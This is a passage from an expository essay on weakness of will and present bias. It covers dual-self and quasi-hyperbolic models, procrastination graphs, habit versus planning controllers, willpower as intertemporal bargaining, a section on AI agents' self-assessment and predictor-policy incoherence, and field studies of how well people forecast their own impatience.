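| | She had resolved to wait | She had made no resolution |
|---|---|---|
| She still judges waiting better | Akrasia, and usually weakness of will | Akrasia only |
| She now judges the 100 better | Weakness of will, if she changed her mind too readily | Neither |

Alison McIntyre thinks that someone who breaks a resolution while staying clear about her reasons has usually done better than someone who rationalises giving in. If akrasia were always the worse fault, an agent about to break a resolution could improve her standing by talking herself into believing that the resolution was wrong. The clear-headed agent also keeps the information she would need to do better next time.

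Holton may not have captured the ordinary meaning of "weakness of will". In *What in the world is weakness of will?*, Holton and May tested how people apply the term and concluded that several factors influence their answers and that no single definition fits them. *Akrasia and Ordinary Weakness of Will* defends the more Aristotelian view that akrasia is the basic failure and a broken resolution is an unsuccessful attempt to deal with it. For predicting behaviour, the important point is that an agent can act against its judgement without breaking a resolution, and vice versa.

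### Self-control at a price

Davidson later suggested that akrasia makes most sense if the mind contains partly independent sub-systems, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Weakness of Will*. The economists Shefrin and Thaler had already proposed a similar model in *An Economic Theory of Self-Control* (1977), which treated a person as an organisation with the same problem that an employer has in getting employees to serve the firm's interests.

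A person can be modelled as an organisation with two members, a planner who cares about utility over the whole lifetime and a doer who cares only about utility now. The two exist at the same time, whereas Strotz described a conflict between a person's present self and her later ones (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, *Richard Thaler's Contributions to Behavioral Economics*, 2017). The planner can make the doer consume less through willpower, which is unpleasant to use, or impose rules such as never keeping alcohol at home, which the doer follows imperfectly. How much self-control the person shows therefore depends on its drawbacks and benefits for her.

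The planner holds the self-model here. It can represent the doer's habits and their consequences, but the doer chooses the action and gives those consequences no weight. Telling the doer more about retirement would therefore not help, so the planner has to change what the doer finds attractive or which options it has.

Fudenberg and Levine (2006), in *A Dual Self Model of Impulse Control*, turned this into a more general mathematical model. Each period has two phases. First a patient long-run self may alter the preferences of a short-run self, at some cost in utility to both. Then the short-run self, which cares only about the current period, picks the action it now likes best. If u(a) is the immediate utility of action a, and C(a) is the cost of getting the short-run self to choose it, the long-run self maximises

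u(a₀) − C(a₀) + δ[u(a₁) − C(a₁)] + δ²[u(a₂) − C(a₂)] + …

Bringing about the most tempting action does not reduce utility. In a simple version of the model, bringing about any other action reduces utility by a fixed fraction c of the immediate utility that the short-run self gives up.

Suppose the 100 and the 120 are the utilities the agent gets on the day she receives each reward, and δ is 1. On day 30, waiting means giving up an immediate 100, which reduces her utility by 100c, so waiting is worth 120 − 100c. If c is 0.1, waiting is worth 110 and she waits. If c is 0.3, it is worth 90 and she takes the 100. On day 0, neither option affects the short-run self, so the long-run self could commit to the 120 with almost no loss of utility, and she would do so. An agent with a c of 0.3 would therefore choose differently on the two days, although her long-run valuation of the rewards is the same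 on both.

This agent's self-model is complete, since her long-run self correctly anticipates how her short-run self will respond. With c at 0.3, she still takes the smaller reward. A better forecast would not help, because she already knows how hard it would be to resist, and it is too hard for her.

But it isn't obvious that she is akratic. Fudenberg and Levine prove that, under their assumptions, the game between the two selves has the same solutions as a single agent's optimisation problem. Once the agent counts the effort of resisting, taking the 100 is her best option. If she says that she ought to have waited, she may mean only that waiting would have been better if it had taken no effort. To be strictly akratic, she would have to judge that resisting was worth the effort and still not resist, and the model doesn't allow this.

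Distraction seems to make self-control harder, which is one reason to believe that self-control takes effort. In an experiment by Shiv and Fedorikhin, which Fudenberg and Levine use as evidence for their model, people who had to remember a long number chose chocolate cake over fruit salad more often than people who had to remember a short one. The long number gave them no information about the cake, but remembering it may have left them less able to resist, as in the model, or less able to think about the consequences, which would be closer to Aristotle's explanation.

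Thaler and Shefrin predicted that compulsory pension contributions would raise people's total savings, because compulsory saving takes no willpower. The Academy cites a finding by Chetty and colleagues that they do. This is weaker evidence, since people who never look at their pension statements would also fail to offset the contributions by saving less elsewhere.

The original model's results also depended too much on the timing of decisions, and even on whether the modeller inserted extra periods in which nothing happened. The short-run self cared only about the current period, so the length of a period mattered a great deal. Fudenberg and Levine (2012), in *Timing and Self-Control*, removed the problem by letting the short-run self care somewhat about the future, though it remains impatient. They also added a cognitive resource that tracks how much self-control the agent has used recently.

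### Looking for the two selves in the brain

Fudenberg and Levine also pointed to a brain-scanning experiment that McClure, Laibson, Loewenstein and Cohen published in 2004. Fourteen people chose between sums of $5 to $40, available from the same day to six weeks later. When one of the options was immediate, the ventral striatum and other areas associated with reward were more active. Lateral prefrontal and parietal areas, which take part in calculation and planning, were about equally active whatever the delay. When people chose a later sum over an immediate one, these planning areas were more active than the reward areas. McClure and colleagues concluded that β and δ reflect two separate systems, one impatient and one patient.

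People value an immediate reward more than the same reward later. A brain area that tracked the value of every reward, immediate or delayed, would therefore respond more strongly when money was available that day, even if the brain had no special system for immediate rewards.

Kable and Glimcher (2007), in *The Neural Correlates of Subjective Value During Intertemporal Choice*, distinguished between the two possibilities by keeping the immediate reward fixed and varying the amount and delay of the later one. They used each person's choices to estimate how much that person valued the delayed reward. Activity in the ventral striatum, medial prefrontal cortex and posterior cingulate cortex tracked this value. These are largely the areas that McClure and colleagues had assigned to the impatient system, but a system that responded only to immediate rewards should not have tracked the value of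 delayed ones.

A 2024 meta-analysis, *Charting the brain networks of impulsivity*, fits Kable and Glimcher's interpretation better. Choices of the smaller, earlier reward were associated with largely the same brain network as the subjective value of rewards. Across experiments, no area was consistently more active when people chose the later reward, though failing to find a common area is weaker evidence than finding one.

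Scans of this kind are evidence against a separate brain region that values only immediate rewards. They don't refute the dual-self equations, which Fudenberg and Levine say can equally describe one self with two interacting subsystems. The equations require a cost of control, but that cost doesn't have to arise in any particular part of the brain. A brain could compute a single value for each option and still need effort to override the most tempting one.

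### Habits that ignore what the planner knows

In a 2005 model by Daw, Niv and Dayan, two controllers calculate the value of actions differently. A model-based controller represents what each action leads to and what those outcomes are worth, then searches ahead through the possibilities. A model-free controller stores a single number for each action in each situation and adjusts it after experience. Looking up that number takes little computation, but it doesn't record which outcome made the action worthwhile.

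Psychologists distinguish model-based from model-free control with a devaluation test. A rat learns to press a lever for food. Away from the lever, the experimenter makes the food unappealing, for example by pairing it with illness. The rat then gets the lever back, but pressing it no longer delivers food. A model-based controller links the lever to the food and the food to its new, lower value, so it stops pressing at once. A model-free controller still has the old value for pressing. If that value is 10 and each unrewarded press reduces it by a tenth of its current level, it is still about 3.5 after ten presses. As *Plans, Habits, and Theory of Mind* explains, a model-free system can't change its policy until it directly experiences the consequences.

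Rats with little training behave like the controller that searches ahead, and rats with a lot of training behave like the one that uses stored values. *Integrating cortico-limbic-basal ganglia architectures for learning model-based and model-free navigation strategies* summarises Daw, Niv and Dayan's explanation, in which both controllers run in parallel and the one less uncertain about its prediction takes control. Searching ahead introduces calculation errors that practice does little to remove. The stored values start out unreliable but become more precise with every trial, so they eventually take control. After the food is devalued, their precision is misleading because it reflects hundreds of presses made when the rat still liked the food.

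An over-trained rat may refuse the food when offered it, yet keep pressing the lever. This resembles Aristotle's case of a person who has knowledge but does not use it. Knowledge about oneself could go unused in the same way. A person's planning system may correctly predict that she will open the biscuit tin at four o'clock and regret it, but that prediction will not change the stored value of opening the tin.

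However, a habit of this kind is not necessarily akratic or short-sighted. Someone who drives to her old office a week after moving has made a slip and probably didn't intend to go there. A stored value can also reflect rewards that arrive long after the action, because learning can pass credit back from later steps to earlier ones. Paying every bill on the day it arrives may be a model-free habit with excellent long-run results, while a planner that looks only two steps ahead, or discounts future rewards steeply, can do much worse. The model-free controller therefore shouldn't be equated with Thaler's doer.

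There is causal evidence that people's behaviour depends on the balance between the controllers. *Disruption of Dorsolateral Prefrontal Cortex Decreases Model-Based in Favor of Model-free Control* (Smittenaar, FitzGerald and colleagues, 2013) reports that model-free control became dominant when the right dorsolateral prefrontal cortex was temporarily disrupted. Disrupting the left side impaired model-based control only in people with low working memory.

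It is less clear what determines whether planning or habit controls an action. A 2026 review, *The case for value as a common currency in decision-making*, describes an account in which the brain weighs the accuracy of planning against the time and limited mental resources it uses. If that is right, making planning faster and more accurate should leave fewer decisions to habit. *Goals and Habits in the Brain* discusses another possibility, in which the planning system trains the habit system by replaying examples to it. The planning system would then never need to take control, but its knowledge would affect behaviour only after enough replay.

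### Keeping a conclusion that one judges unjustified

Some philosophers argue that when people act against their own judgement, the judgement can be what is wrong. In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn believes that he ought to turn in Jim, who has escaped from slavery, but he doesn't. In forming this belief, he gives weight to the owner's property rights and ignores his friendship with Jim. McIntyre and Nomy Arpaly argue that an akratic action like this can be more rational than following the judgement. Defenders of the traditional view reply that Huck still reasons badly, because he disregards his own conclusion about what his reasons support.

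*Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?* (Agolli, 2026) makes a related argument about belief. An agent is epistemically akratic if it believes something while also believing that its evidence doesn't justify the belief. In Agolli's example, an AI agent correctly works out that attackers can exploit a function in a software library. An evaluator with an excellent record finds no specific error but warns that investigations like this one are usually defective. The part of the agent that judges whether its conclusions are justified accepts the warning, but the agent keeps its conclusion. Because the argument concerns belief, it doesn't directly excuse a language model that recommends one action and takes another.

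The obvious design is a veto that withdraws any conclusion the agent rejects when assessing itself. The best defence of this design comes from the philosopher Maria Lasonen-Aarnio's work on human reasoners. People can't normally tell accurate warnings from misleading ones, because that would require sensitivity to errors they had failed to detect. If warnings are usually right, the best available policy is to heed them all.

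Agolli replies that an AI system might have that sensitivity in a form it can't use when assessing itself. Orgad and colleagues trained a classifier on a language model's internal states to separate its correct answers from its incorrect ones. On one set of questions, the classifier scored 0.85 and asking the model about its own answers scored 0.74, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Kumaran and colleagues found that a model's internal confidence predicted whether it would abandon an answer after contrary advice.

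Suppose 1,000 conclusions have each received a warning, and 100 of them rest on sound reasoning while 900 do not. Keeping a sound conclusion earns a point, keeping an unsound one loses a point, and withdrawing either scores nothing. An agent that withdraws every conclusion scores 0, and one that keeps them all scores −800. If an internal signal is present in 95 of the sound cases and 45 of the unsound ones, an agent that keeps a conclusion only when the signal is present scores 95 − 45 = 50.

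Agolli then gives the self-assessment a separate clue and no access to the signal. The self-assessment is correct in 920 of the 1,000 cases. But its veto changes the outcome only when it rejects a conclusion the agent would otherwise keep, which happens in 101 cases. The reasoning is sound in 57 of those cases and unsound in 44, so the veto is wrong more often than right and lowers the score from 50 to 37.

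Agolli doesn't conclude that the agent should ignore the self-assessment. Suppose that reporting a conclusion carries the same gains and losses, and that a perfect check subtracts 0.2 points. Checking the disputed conclusions raises their average payoff from about 0.13 to 0.36. Checking the conclusions that the self-assessment approves, of which 38 out of 39 are sound, lowers their average payoff from about 0.95 to 0.77. The agent does best if it keeps the disputed conclusions and treats its own disapproval as a reason to check them. Agolli leaves open whether the resulting state is fully rational and would prefer to give the self-assessment access to the signal, which would remove the conflict.

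The result depends on how often the signal appears in unsound cases and on the assumption of equal stakes. If the signal were present in 99 of the unsound cases instead of 45, the agent that relied on it would score −4 and do worse than one that always gave way. If the loss from keeping an unsound conclusion were more than about 1.3 times the gain from keeping a sound one, the veto would be the better policy for the 101 disputed cases. In security work or medicine, the loss could easily be that large relative to the gain.

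A sceptic can also deny that the agent has two conflicting beliefs, since a language model may give incompatible answers merely because it received two different prompts. Agolli proposes changing the signal to see whether this affects whether the agent keeps its conclusion but not its self-assessment, then changing the evaluator's record to see whether this affects the self-assessment but not whether the agent keeps its conclusion.

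The most serious objection is that nobody has shown that any current system fits the description. The classifier experiments measured whether answers were correct, but the argument depends on a signal of whether the reasoning was sound, and one that still works after a credible warning. Agolli concedes both points. An agent can also keep a rejected conclusion by mistake, like an auditing program that infers a double payment from two matching invoice numbers in a ledger where numbers often repeat. From the outside, its conflict looks the same as the one in the software case. Without a signal tested on disputed cases, the designer has only the first comparison, in which giving way scores 0 and holding firm scores −800.

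## What changes when an agent foresees its own impatience

An agent who knows that she will be impatient next week can allow for it today. *Doing It Now or Later* (O'Donoghue and Rabin, 1999) showed that this foresight can improve her choices or make them worse, depending on whether an action's drawbacks or its rewards come first. The economists who first discussed such foresight had expected it to help.

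In their model, an agent has to do something exactly once within a fixed number of weeks. Each week she either does it or waits, and she can't commit herself to a later date. A patient agent has β = 1. The naive and sophisticated agents have the same β below 1 and differ only in that the naive one expects to be patient from next week on. The examples that follow use β = 1/2 and δ = 1 unless stated otherwise, so anything after the current week counts half as much.

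### The same four numbers as costs and as rewards

Suppose the agent has to write a report on one of the next four Saturdays and will miss that day's film at the cinema. The films are worth 3, 5, 8 and 13 to her, in that order. The reward for the report is the same whenever she writes it, so only the missed film matters. A patient agent writes it on the first Saturday and misses the film worth 3.

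In week 1, the naive agent compares missing the 3 now with missing the 5 next week, which feels like 2.5, so she waits. She waits again in week 2, when she compares 5 with 4, and in week 3, when she compares 8 with 6.5. In week 4, she has to write the report and misses the 13.

Now suppose she has a voucher for one of the four films instead of a report to write. The numbers are now rewards, and a patient agent waits for the 13. The naive agent intends to wait too. In weeks 1 and 2, the 13 feels like 6.5, which is more than 3 or 5, so she waits. In week 3 she can have 8 at once, and she takes it.

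To find out what the sophisticated agent does, we have to work backwards from week 4, because the value of waiting depends on what she would do later.

| Week | Report: cost of writing now, against waiting | Voucher: value of going now, against waiting |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 13, with no alternative: writes | 13, with no alternative: goes |
| 3 | 8 against 6.5 (she would write in week 4): waits | 8 against 6.5 (she would go in week 4): goes |
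| 2 | 5 against 6.5 (she would write in week 4): writes | 5 against 4 (she would go in week 3): goes |
| 1 | 3 against 2.5 (she would write in week 2): waits | 3 against 2.5 (she would go in week 2): goes |

The agent who foresees her impatience writes the report in week 2 and misses the reward worth 5, which is much better than missing the one worth 13. But she uses the voucher in week 1 and gets a reward worth only 3, while the naive agent gets one worth 8.

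The sophisticated agent expects less of her later selves than the naive agent does, so waiting looks worse to her. O'Donoghue and Rabin prove that in this one-task model she never acts later than the naive agent. When the sacrifice is immediate, present bias makes people act too late, so her pessimism helps. In week 2 the naive agent thinks she will lose the 8 if she waits, while the sophisticated agent knows she will lose the 13. When the reward is immediate, present bias makes people act too early, and her pessimism makes her act even earlier. She knows that in week 3 she would not hold out for the 13, so waiting is less attractive in week 2, and therefore in week 1 too.

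Foresight can even make an impatient agent act before a patient one would. In another of their examples, a student has to write a paper on Friday, Saturday or Sunday, and will miss the sports broadcast on the day she writes. The paper is worth 12 if she writes it on Friday and 18 on either other day, and the broadcasts are worth 3, 8 and 13, in that order. A patient student writes on Saturday, for a net gain of 10. The sophisticated student knows that on Saturday she would put it off until Sunday and gain only 5, so she writes it on Friday and gains 9. The naive student ends up writing on Sunday.

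Foresight can also help with immediate rewards that have delayed costs. Suppose an agent must choose one of three options, each available in a different week. The week 1 option gives her nothing and costs 1 later, the week 2 option gives her 5 at once and costs 8 later, and the week 3 option gives her 1 at no cost. The naive agent expects to wait for week 3, but gives in during week 2 and ends up with −3. The sophisticated agent foresees this and takes the week 1 option, ending up with −1. No agent with consistent preferences would accept a pure loss when a free gain was available, so this choice shows a self-control problem even when nobody has offered her a commitment device.

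### Small biases and small errors about oneself

These losses can be large even when the bias is tiny. O'Donoghue and Rabin weight all weeks equally when scoring each outcome, and assume that no single reward or cost exceeds some amount X, so an agent can lose at most 2X. When costs are immediate, a sophisticated agent loses at most (1 − β)/β times X compared with a patient one, or about 5 percent of X at β = 0.95. A naive agent can lose almost 2X at any β below 1, because she can repeat a small mistake many times. When rewards are immediate, the naive agent's loss shrinks as the bias does, but the sophisticated agent can lose almost 2X.

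Real people seem to fall between full naivety and full sophistication. O'Donoghue and Rabin later described partially naive agents, who know they are present-biased but underestimate how much. Suppose an agent's β is 0.5, but she expects it to be 0.6 from next week on. In both four-week examples, she does what the sophisticated agent does. If she expects 0.7, she behaves like the naive agent, because she believes that in week 3 she would write the report, or hold out for the best film. This slightly larger error leaves her 8 worse off in the report example and 5 better off in the voucher example.

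### Plans as paths through a graph

Most projects have several steps and more than one way to finish. In *Time-Inconsistent Planning: A Computational Problem in Behavioral Economics*, Kleinberg and Oren (2014) represent a project as a graph, where each node is a state of progress and each arrow is a step with a cost. The agent starts at node s and has to reach node t. To choose a route, a naive agent adds the cost of the next step to β times the cost of all the steps after it. She takes the first step of the route with the lowest total, then recalculates from the next node. In Fomin and Strømme's example, the student who dropped out of his course on the last day was following a path through such a graph. *Structural Approach to Guiding a Present-Biased Agent* (2026) uses the same model to study how somebody else can get the agent to complete the important tasks.

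In one of Kleinberg and Oren's graphs, the agent has three routes.

| Route | True cost | As it looks from s | As it looks from c |
|---|---|---|---|
| s–a–b–t | 16 + 2 + 2 = 20 | 18 | |
| s–c–d–t | 8 + 8 + 8 = 24 | 16 | 12 |
| s–c–e–t | 8 + 2 + 16 = 26 | 17 | 10 |

The naive agent sets out for c, planning to continue through d. At c she prefers e, and her total comes to 26, the highest of any route. A sophisticated agent foresees this change of mind, so she knows that going to c means taking the third route. From s, that route's total still looks lower to her than the first one's, at 17 against 18, so she takes the same route as the naive agent and also ends up with 26, even though she predicted her own behavior perfectly.

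Naivety does far more harm in other graphs. Suppose a job takes 1 unit of effort today, and each day's delay multiplies that by 1.5. Tomorrow's 1.5 feels like 0.75, so the naive agent waits, and she makes the same calculation every day. If the deadline is twenty days away, the job eventually takes her about 3,325 units. Kleinberg and Oren prove that if the ratio of the naive agent's effort to the minimum possible grows exponentially with the size of the graph, the graph must contain a large copy of this procrastination structure.

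A sophisticated agent does the same job either at once or a day later, with a total effort of at most 1.5. Kleinberg, Oren and Raghavan prove in *Planning Problems for Sophisticated Agents with Present Bias* (2016) that in any graph her total effort is at most 1/β times the minimum possible, or twice the minimum when β is 1/2.

The proof works backwards from the goal and counts present costs at b = 1/β times their size, which is equivalent to counting later costs at β times theirs. The inductive assumption is that the agent's total cost from every later node would be at most b times the minimum. One of her options now is to take the best first step and then do whatever she would do from there. She perceives the cost of this option as b times the cost of that step plus at most b times the minimum cost of the rest, which is at most b times the cheapest total. The route she chooses looks no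 more expensive than this, and its true cost is lower than it looks because she exaggerates the cost of her next step, so its true cost is also at most b times the minimum.

The guarantees are reversed when the agent's choices bring rewards instead of costs. A naive agent always gets at least β times the best possible total, while a sophisticated agent may get an exponentially small fraction of it. Suppose a prize starts at 1 and grows by half every day for twenty days. The sophisticated agent knows that each of her later selves would take the prize immediately, so she takes it at the start and gets 1. The naive agent waits until the day before the last and gets about 2,217.

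These worst cases don't show which agent does better on a typical project. Even with costs, the sophisticated agent sometimes does worse than the naive one. Suppose an agent counts future costs at half their size. She can pay 100 today and then do a small chore, which costs 1 tomorrow or 1.9 the day after. Her other option is to pay 201.8 tomorrow. The naive agent expects to do the chore promptly, so the first option looks like 100.5 to her and the second like 100.9. She takes the first, puts off the chore and pays 101.9 in total. The sophisticated agent knows that she would put off the chore, which adds 0.9 to its cost, so the first option looks like 100.95 to her. She chooses the second and pays almost twice as much as the naive agent.

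Kleinberg and colleagues also found that underestimating one's bias even slightly can remove the guarantee. Suppose the agent with a β of 0.5 expects it to be 0.6, and the effort a job requires grows by 80 percent a day. Tomorrow's effort feels like 0.9 times today's, so she waits. She expects to do the job tomorrow, because she thinks the following day's effort will then feel like 1.08 times that day's. She makes the same mistake every day, and after ten days the job takes about 357 times the original effort. The same misjudgement did her no harm in the four-week examples. An agent who overestimates her bias is much safer. If she thinks her β is 0.4 when it is 0.5, she spends at most 2.5 times the minimum effort.

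### Starting only what one will finish

So far the agent has had to reach the goal. If she can give up, foresight also helps because a sophisticated agent never starts a project that she will abandon. In an example from Kleinberg and Oren, a student must complete two projects during a three-week course. A week takes 1 unit of effort if she does no project, 4 if she does one and 9 if she does both. Passing is worth 16 units, but it feels like 8 until she gets it. The naive student puts off both projects until the last week, then drops out because the effort of 9 is more than the 8 that passing feels worth. If the instructor requires one project by the end of week 2, she passes. A sophisticated student doesn't need the deadline, since she can see in week 2 that another delay would mean dropping out.

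But foresight also makes her harder to motivate. Kleinberg and colleagues describe a two-stage job. The first stage takes 3 units of effort, and the second takes 3 if she does it straight away or 5 if she puts it off. For a reward of 9, she starts and finishes. She knows she would never complete a postponed second stage for that reward, so she won't postpone it. For a reward of 10, she would complete it even after postponing, so she knows she would postpone it. The whole job then looks like too much effort, and she never starts. For a reward of 11, she is again willing to start.

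### Binding every later self

A sophisticated agent has a reason to restrict her later choices. In the voucher example, if she cancelled the week 3 showing, she would wait in week 2, because 6.5 is more than 5, and also in week 1. Her reward would rise from 3 to 13. More generally, Kleinberg and colleagues prove that deleting a small fraction of a graph's arrows can bring a sophisticated agent's reward much closer to the best possible total.

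An agent who can bind her later selves perfectly can still act short-sightedly today. Suppose she faces the earlier choice, between 100 on one day and 120 on the next, every day starting today, with β = 0.7 and δ = 1, and can fix all her future choices now at no cost. When she compares two later dates, β multiplies both rewards and cancels out, so she binds herself to wait for the 120 in tomorrow's offer and in every offer after it. But today's 100 is immediate, and she values tomorrow's 120 at only 84. By her present standard, the best plan is therefore to take the 100 today and be patient from tomorrow on.

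She will never depart from this plan, so her reversals are over. Without the binding she would have lost 20 on every offer, and now she loses 20 only once. She still has that one loss because the plan itself is present-biased, and its size depends on what is at stake on the day she makes the plan. If today's offer were 100,000 now or 120,000 later, perfect self-binding would leave her 20,000 short.

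An agent that could rewrite its own preferences would be in the same position. It would gladly set β to 1 starting tomorrow, and tomorrow's self would not want to undo the change, but today's self would still have no reason to give up today's 100. Self-modification can therefore end reversals without correcting the present bias of the agent that makes the change. If tomorrow's self could reopen the plan while β was still 0.7, it would make the same exception for itself and postpone patience by another day, as would each later self.

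Most people can bind themselves only imperfectly, and sometimes they can use a second bias to do it. In *Planning with Multiple Biases*, Kleinberg, Oren and Raghavan (2017) consider someone who wants to take a yoga class that is worth 19 to her and takes 10 units of effort. A basic membership costs 1, plus 2 for the class, while a deluxe membership costs 4 and includes it. With β at 1/2 and no other bias, a sophisticated agent buys neither, because she knows that she wouldn't go. If she also hates wasting money she has already spent, and knows it, she buys the deluxe membership, because she would go to the class to avoid wasting 4 but not to avoid wasting 1. She pays 1 more than the basic membership and class would cost, but gains 5 overall.

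### Willpower as a bargain with oneself

Perfect binding let the agent make an exception for today. She might do better if she could only choose between waiting every time and never waiting. Waiting today makes her feel 16 worse off, because the delayed reward is worth 84 to her now and the immediate one is worth 100. Each later offer adds 0.7 × 20 = 14 to the value of always waiting, so with at least two later offers she prefers to wait every time, including today.

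George Ainslie, who proposed hyperbolic discounting, thinks willpower works in much this way. In *Intertemporal Bargaining in Addiction* (2013), he argues that a person comes to see large future benefits as depending on her regularly making the same choice, such as not drinking. Each choice then serves as a test case for what she can expect of her future selves. If she drinks tonight, she loses one sober evening and her grounds for expecting to stay sober. Because this expectation gives her more to lose by drinking, she needs no separate faculty of will.

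The effect doesn't require the β–δ model. *Choice Bundling Increases Valuation of Delayed Losses More Than Gains* uses the hyperbolic formula with k = 0.003 per day, at which $900 in a year is worth about $430 now, so a person offered $450 today takes it. If she must decide now for both this choice and an identical one a year later, the two smaller payments are worth about $665 now and the two larger ones about $712, so she chooses the larger ones. Combining choices would not change an exponential discounter's mind, because she ranks the two payments the same way in every pair.

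In everyday life, only the agent's own expectations tie the choices together. Suppose she will get ten more offers of 100 or 120. Let p be the chance that she will wait on each of them if she waits today, and q the chance if she doesn't. Waiting today is worth it when

10 × 14 × (p − q) > 16,

which means that p must exceed q by more than about 0.11. Her general confidence in herself is irrelevant. If she is sure that she will be patient in future whatever she does today, then p and q are both 1, and she takes the 100. She also takes it if she is sure that she will always give in. Any convincing excuse for treating today as an exception has the same effect, because it reduces the difference between p and q. This may be why Ainslie calls the mechanism potentially strong but somewhat rigid.

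Experiments give the idea some support. The review *Behavioral trainings and manipulations to reduce delay discounting* found four experiments on combining choices, three of them with positive results. In two of the four, people chose repeatedly between a smaller, sooner reward and a larger, later one. Some were told that their first choice would usually predict their later ones, and they discounted the future less, even though they could still change their minds. Participants who had to make a single choice for the whole series discounted less still. People's expectations about their later choices can therefore matter, but here the experimenters suggested those expectations, and people may not form them on their own.

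O'Donoghue and Rabin point out that an agent can learn about her later selves from her past choices only if she doesn't already know her β. If she knows it exactly, she learns nothing new about her impatience by waiting another day. A perfect self-model would therefore remove one reason for p and q to differ.

### How distrust of oneself can last

p and q can also differ when the agent knows herself perfectly, because her later selves may respond to what earlier ones did. Suppose that after each offer there is a 90 percent chance of another the next day, so she always expects nine more on average. She might follow the rule "wait if I have always waited before, otherwise take the 100". Waiting today feels 16 worse but protects later gains worth 9 × 14 = 126, so she keeps to the rule. If she ever takes the 100, she expects to take it every time from then on. She is right about this too, because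 waiting would no longer gain her anything by her present standard.

But she might equally take the 100 every day from the start. If she knows she will take it tomorrow whatever she does today, she should take it today too. Both patterns are stable, and she has the same β and predicts herself correctly in both, so accurate self-prediction doesn't determine whether she is patient. The patient pattern also requires that she not know which offer is the last. If she knew, she would take the 100 then, and the pattern would unravel backwards, as it did with the voucher.

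Self-distrust can persist even without present bias. *Agents Can Get Stuck in Self-distrusting Equilibria*, a post on an AI alignment forum, describes Dean, who thinks of himself as hard-working but stays up late every night. He would do better to go to bed early and work well the next day, but he doesn't believe he would use the day properly. Suppose going to bed early is worth 10 if he then works hard and nothing if he doesn't, while an extra hour of work tonight is worth 4. He then stays up whenever he thinks his chance of working hard the next day is below 40 percent. Because he never goes to bed early, he never finds out whether his doubt is justified.

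The post also contains a formal model in which an agent's successive selves share one reward function and an ordinary discount factor. Each self correctly predicts what its successors will do and chooses its best response, yet together they get less reward than they could. They keep to a bad routine because each expects later selves to punish any departure from it. One weakness of the model, acknowledged in the post, is that a later self may have no reason to carry out the punishment. Dean's case avoids this problem because it requires no punishment, only his doubt that the effort will pay off.

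### Agents that act as if someone worse will take over

Some AI systems also choose as if they distrusted their later moves, but for a different reason. A developer can train a model to predict how other agents behave, then turn it into an agent by having it predict what a successful agent would do next and taking that action. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) shows that such an agent can play badly even if its predictions are perfect.

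They illustrate this with a three-round game in which the player chooses a diamond or a heart each round. Choosing three diamonds always wins. Choosing a heart in the first round wins half the time, whatever the player chooses next. Any other sequence loses, so the best strategy is to choose diamonds every round.

Suppose the model has learned from players who choose at random. Half of them start with a diamond, and a quarter of those win, so 1/8 of all players start with a diamond and win. The other half start with a heart, and half of those win, so 1/4 of all players start with a heart and win. Only a third of winners therefore started with a diamond, and when asked what a winner would do first, the model correctly gives the diamond a probability of 1/3 and the heart 2/3. An agent that follows these probabilities usually starts with a heart and wins only two games in three. Yet if it did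 start with a diamond, it would play the other two rounds perfectly, because every winner who started with a diamond played them perfectly.

Douglas and colleagues call this predictor–policy incoherence. The agent avoids the diamond because the random players usually wasted it, even though the agent would not. In effect, it evaluates its first move as if a less competent player would make the rest. This resembles impatience, since the agent passes up a plan that needs several good moves in a row. But it involves no discounting, because the reward arrives at the end of the game whichever card the agent plays.

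A larger model, or more games between random players, would not help, because 1/3 is already the correct share of winners in the training data who started with a diamond. The agent needs information about its own play. It always wins after a first diamond, so when the developer retrains the model on the agent's own games, half of the winners start with one. Further rounds of retraining raise the share to two thirds and then four fifths. Douglas and colleagues prove that repeating this process leads to an optimal policy in games of limited length with finitely many states and actions, provided that the original policy gave every action some chance.

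They also tested the idea on noughts and crosses. They trained a small model on all 255,168 possible games, asked it to play like a winner, and had it play a random opponent. With a win worth 1 and a draw worth one half, it averaged 0.71 when it moved first, and 0.83 after two rounds of retraining on its own games. Their measure of incoherence did not fall steadily over those two rounds, but the theory predicts that it will vanish only in the long run. A later paper, *Incoherence in Goal-Conditioned Autoregressive Models* (2025), notes that a policy can be coherent without being optimal. Its experiments also used only small artificial environments.

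Dean's forecast might be correct, and he could test it by going to bed early once. The card player's implicit forecast is wrong, and watching more random players won't correct it. Developers usually train AI assistants further on their own outputs, for example by reinforcement learning from human feedback. Douglas and colleagues suggest that correcting forecasts like this may be one way such training makes models more capable, but they did not test the idea on full-scale language models.

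## Whether self-knowledge makes people more patient

O'Donoghue and Rabin's model leaves open how well real people foresee their own impatience, and whether those who foresee it do any better. To find out, researchers have asked gym members, payday borrowers, phone users and people doing tedious typing what they would do, then tracked what they did. The forecasts ranged from very poor to nearly exact. Experienced payday borrowers, who correctly expected to borrow again, were among the most accurate.

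### How far off the forecasts are

DellaVigna and Malmendier, in *Paying Not to Go to the Gym* (2006), followed 7,752 members of three health clubs in New England. Members could pay about $10 a visit with a ten-visit pass, or a flat monthly fee. Those who paid an unsubsidised fee of more than $70 a month averaged only 4.4 visits a month in their first six months, so each visit cost them about $17. Four in five would have spent less by paying per visit.

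This alone doesn't show that they misjudged themselves. Someone who foresees her own laziness might choose the flat fee because it makes every further visit free. But she would have no reason to keep paying after she had stopped going, and members waited an average of 2.3 full months after their last visit to cancel, which cost them $187. Cancelling took a letter or a trip to the club. A naive agent who always plans to send the letter next week would delay like this, but so would someone who forgot. DellaVigna and Malmendier think pressure from sales staff could also explain most of their findings.

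They have little direct evidence on forecasts. They interviewed 48 people in a Californian shopping mall, and the health-club users among them expected to go 9.5 times in the following month. The New England members averaged 4.2 visits a month, but they were not the people interviewed.

In *Who Chooses Commitment?* (2019), Carrera, Royer and colleagues asked 1,248 members of one gym in the American Midwest to predict their attendance over the next four weeks at various rates of pay per visit, then recorded how often they went. Members expected to go more often than they did. The researchers estimate that members had an average β, a measure of present bias, of 0.55, but that those who had received no special information expected their future selves to act on a β of 0.86. These members foresaw about 30 percent of their bias, measured as the distance of β from 1.

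Augenblick and Rabin found even less foresight in *An Experiment on Time Preference and Misprediction in Unpleasant Tasks* (2019). Over seven weeks, 100 participants chose how many transcription tasks to do at different wages, either immediately or on a later date, and predicted what they would choose when the work was due to start right away. They took on 10 to 12 percent fewer tasks when they had to start right away, which implies a β of about 0.83. Augenblick and Rabin estimate that participants foresaw only 9 to 18 percent of this bias, and so expected their β to be roughly 0.97 or 0.98.

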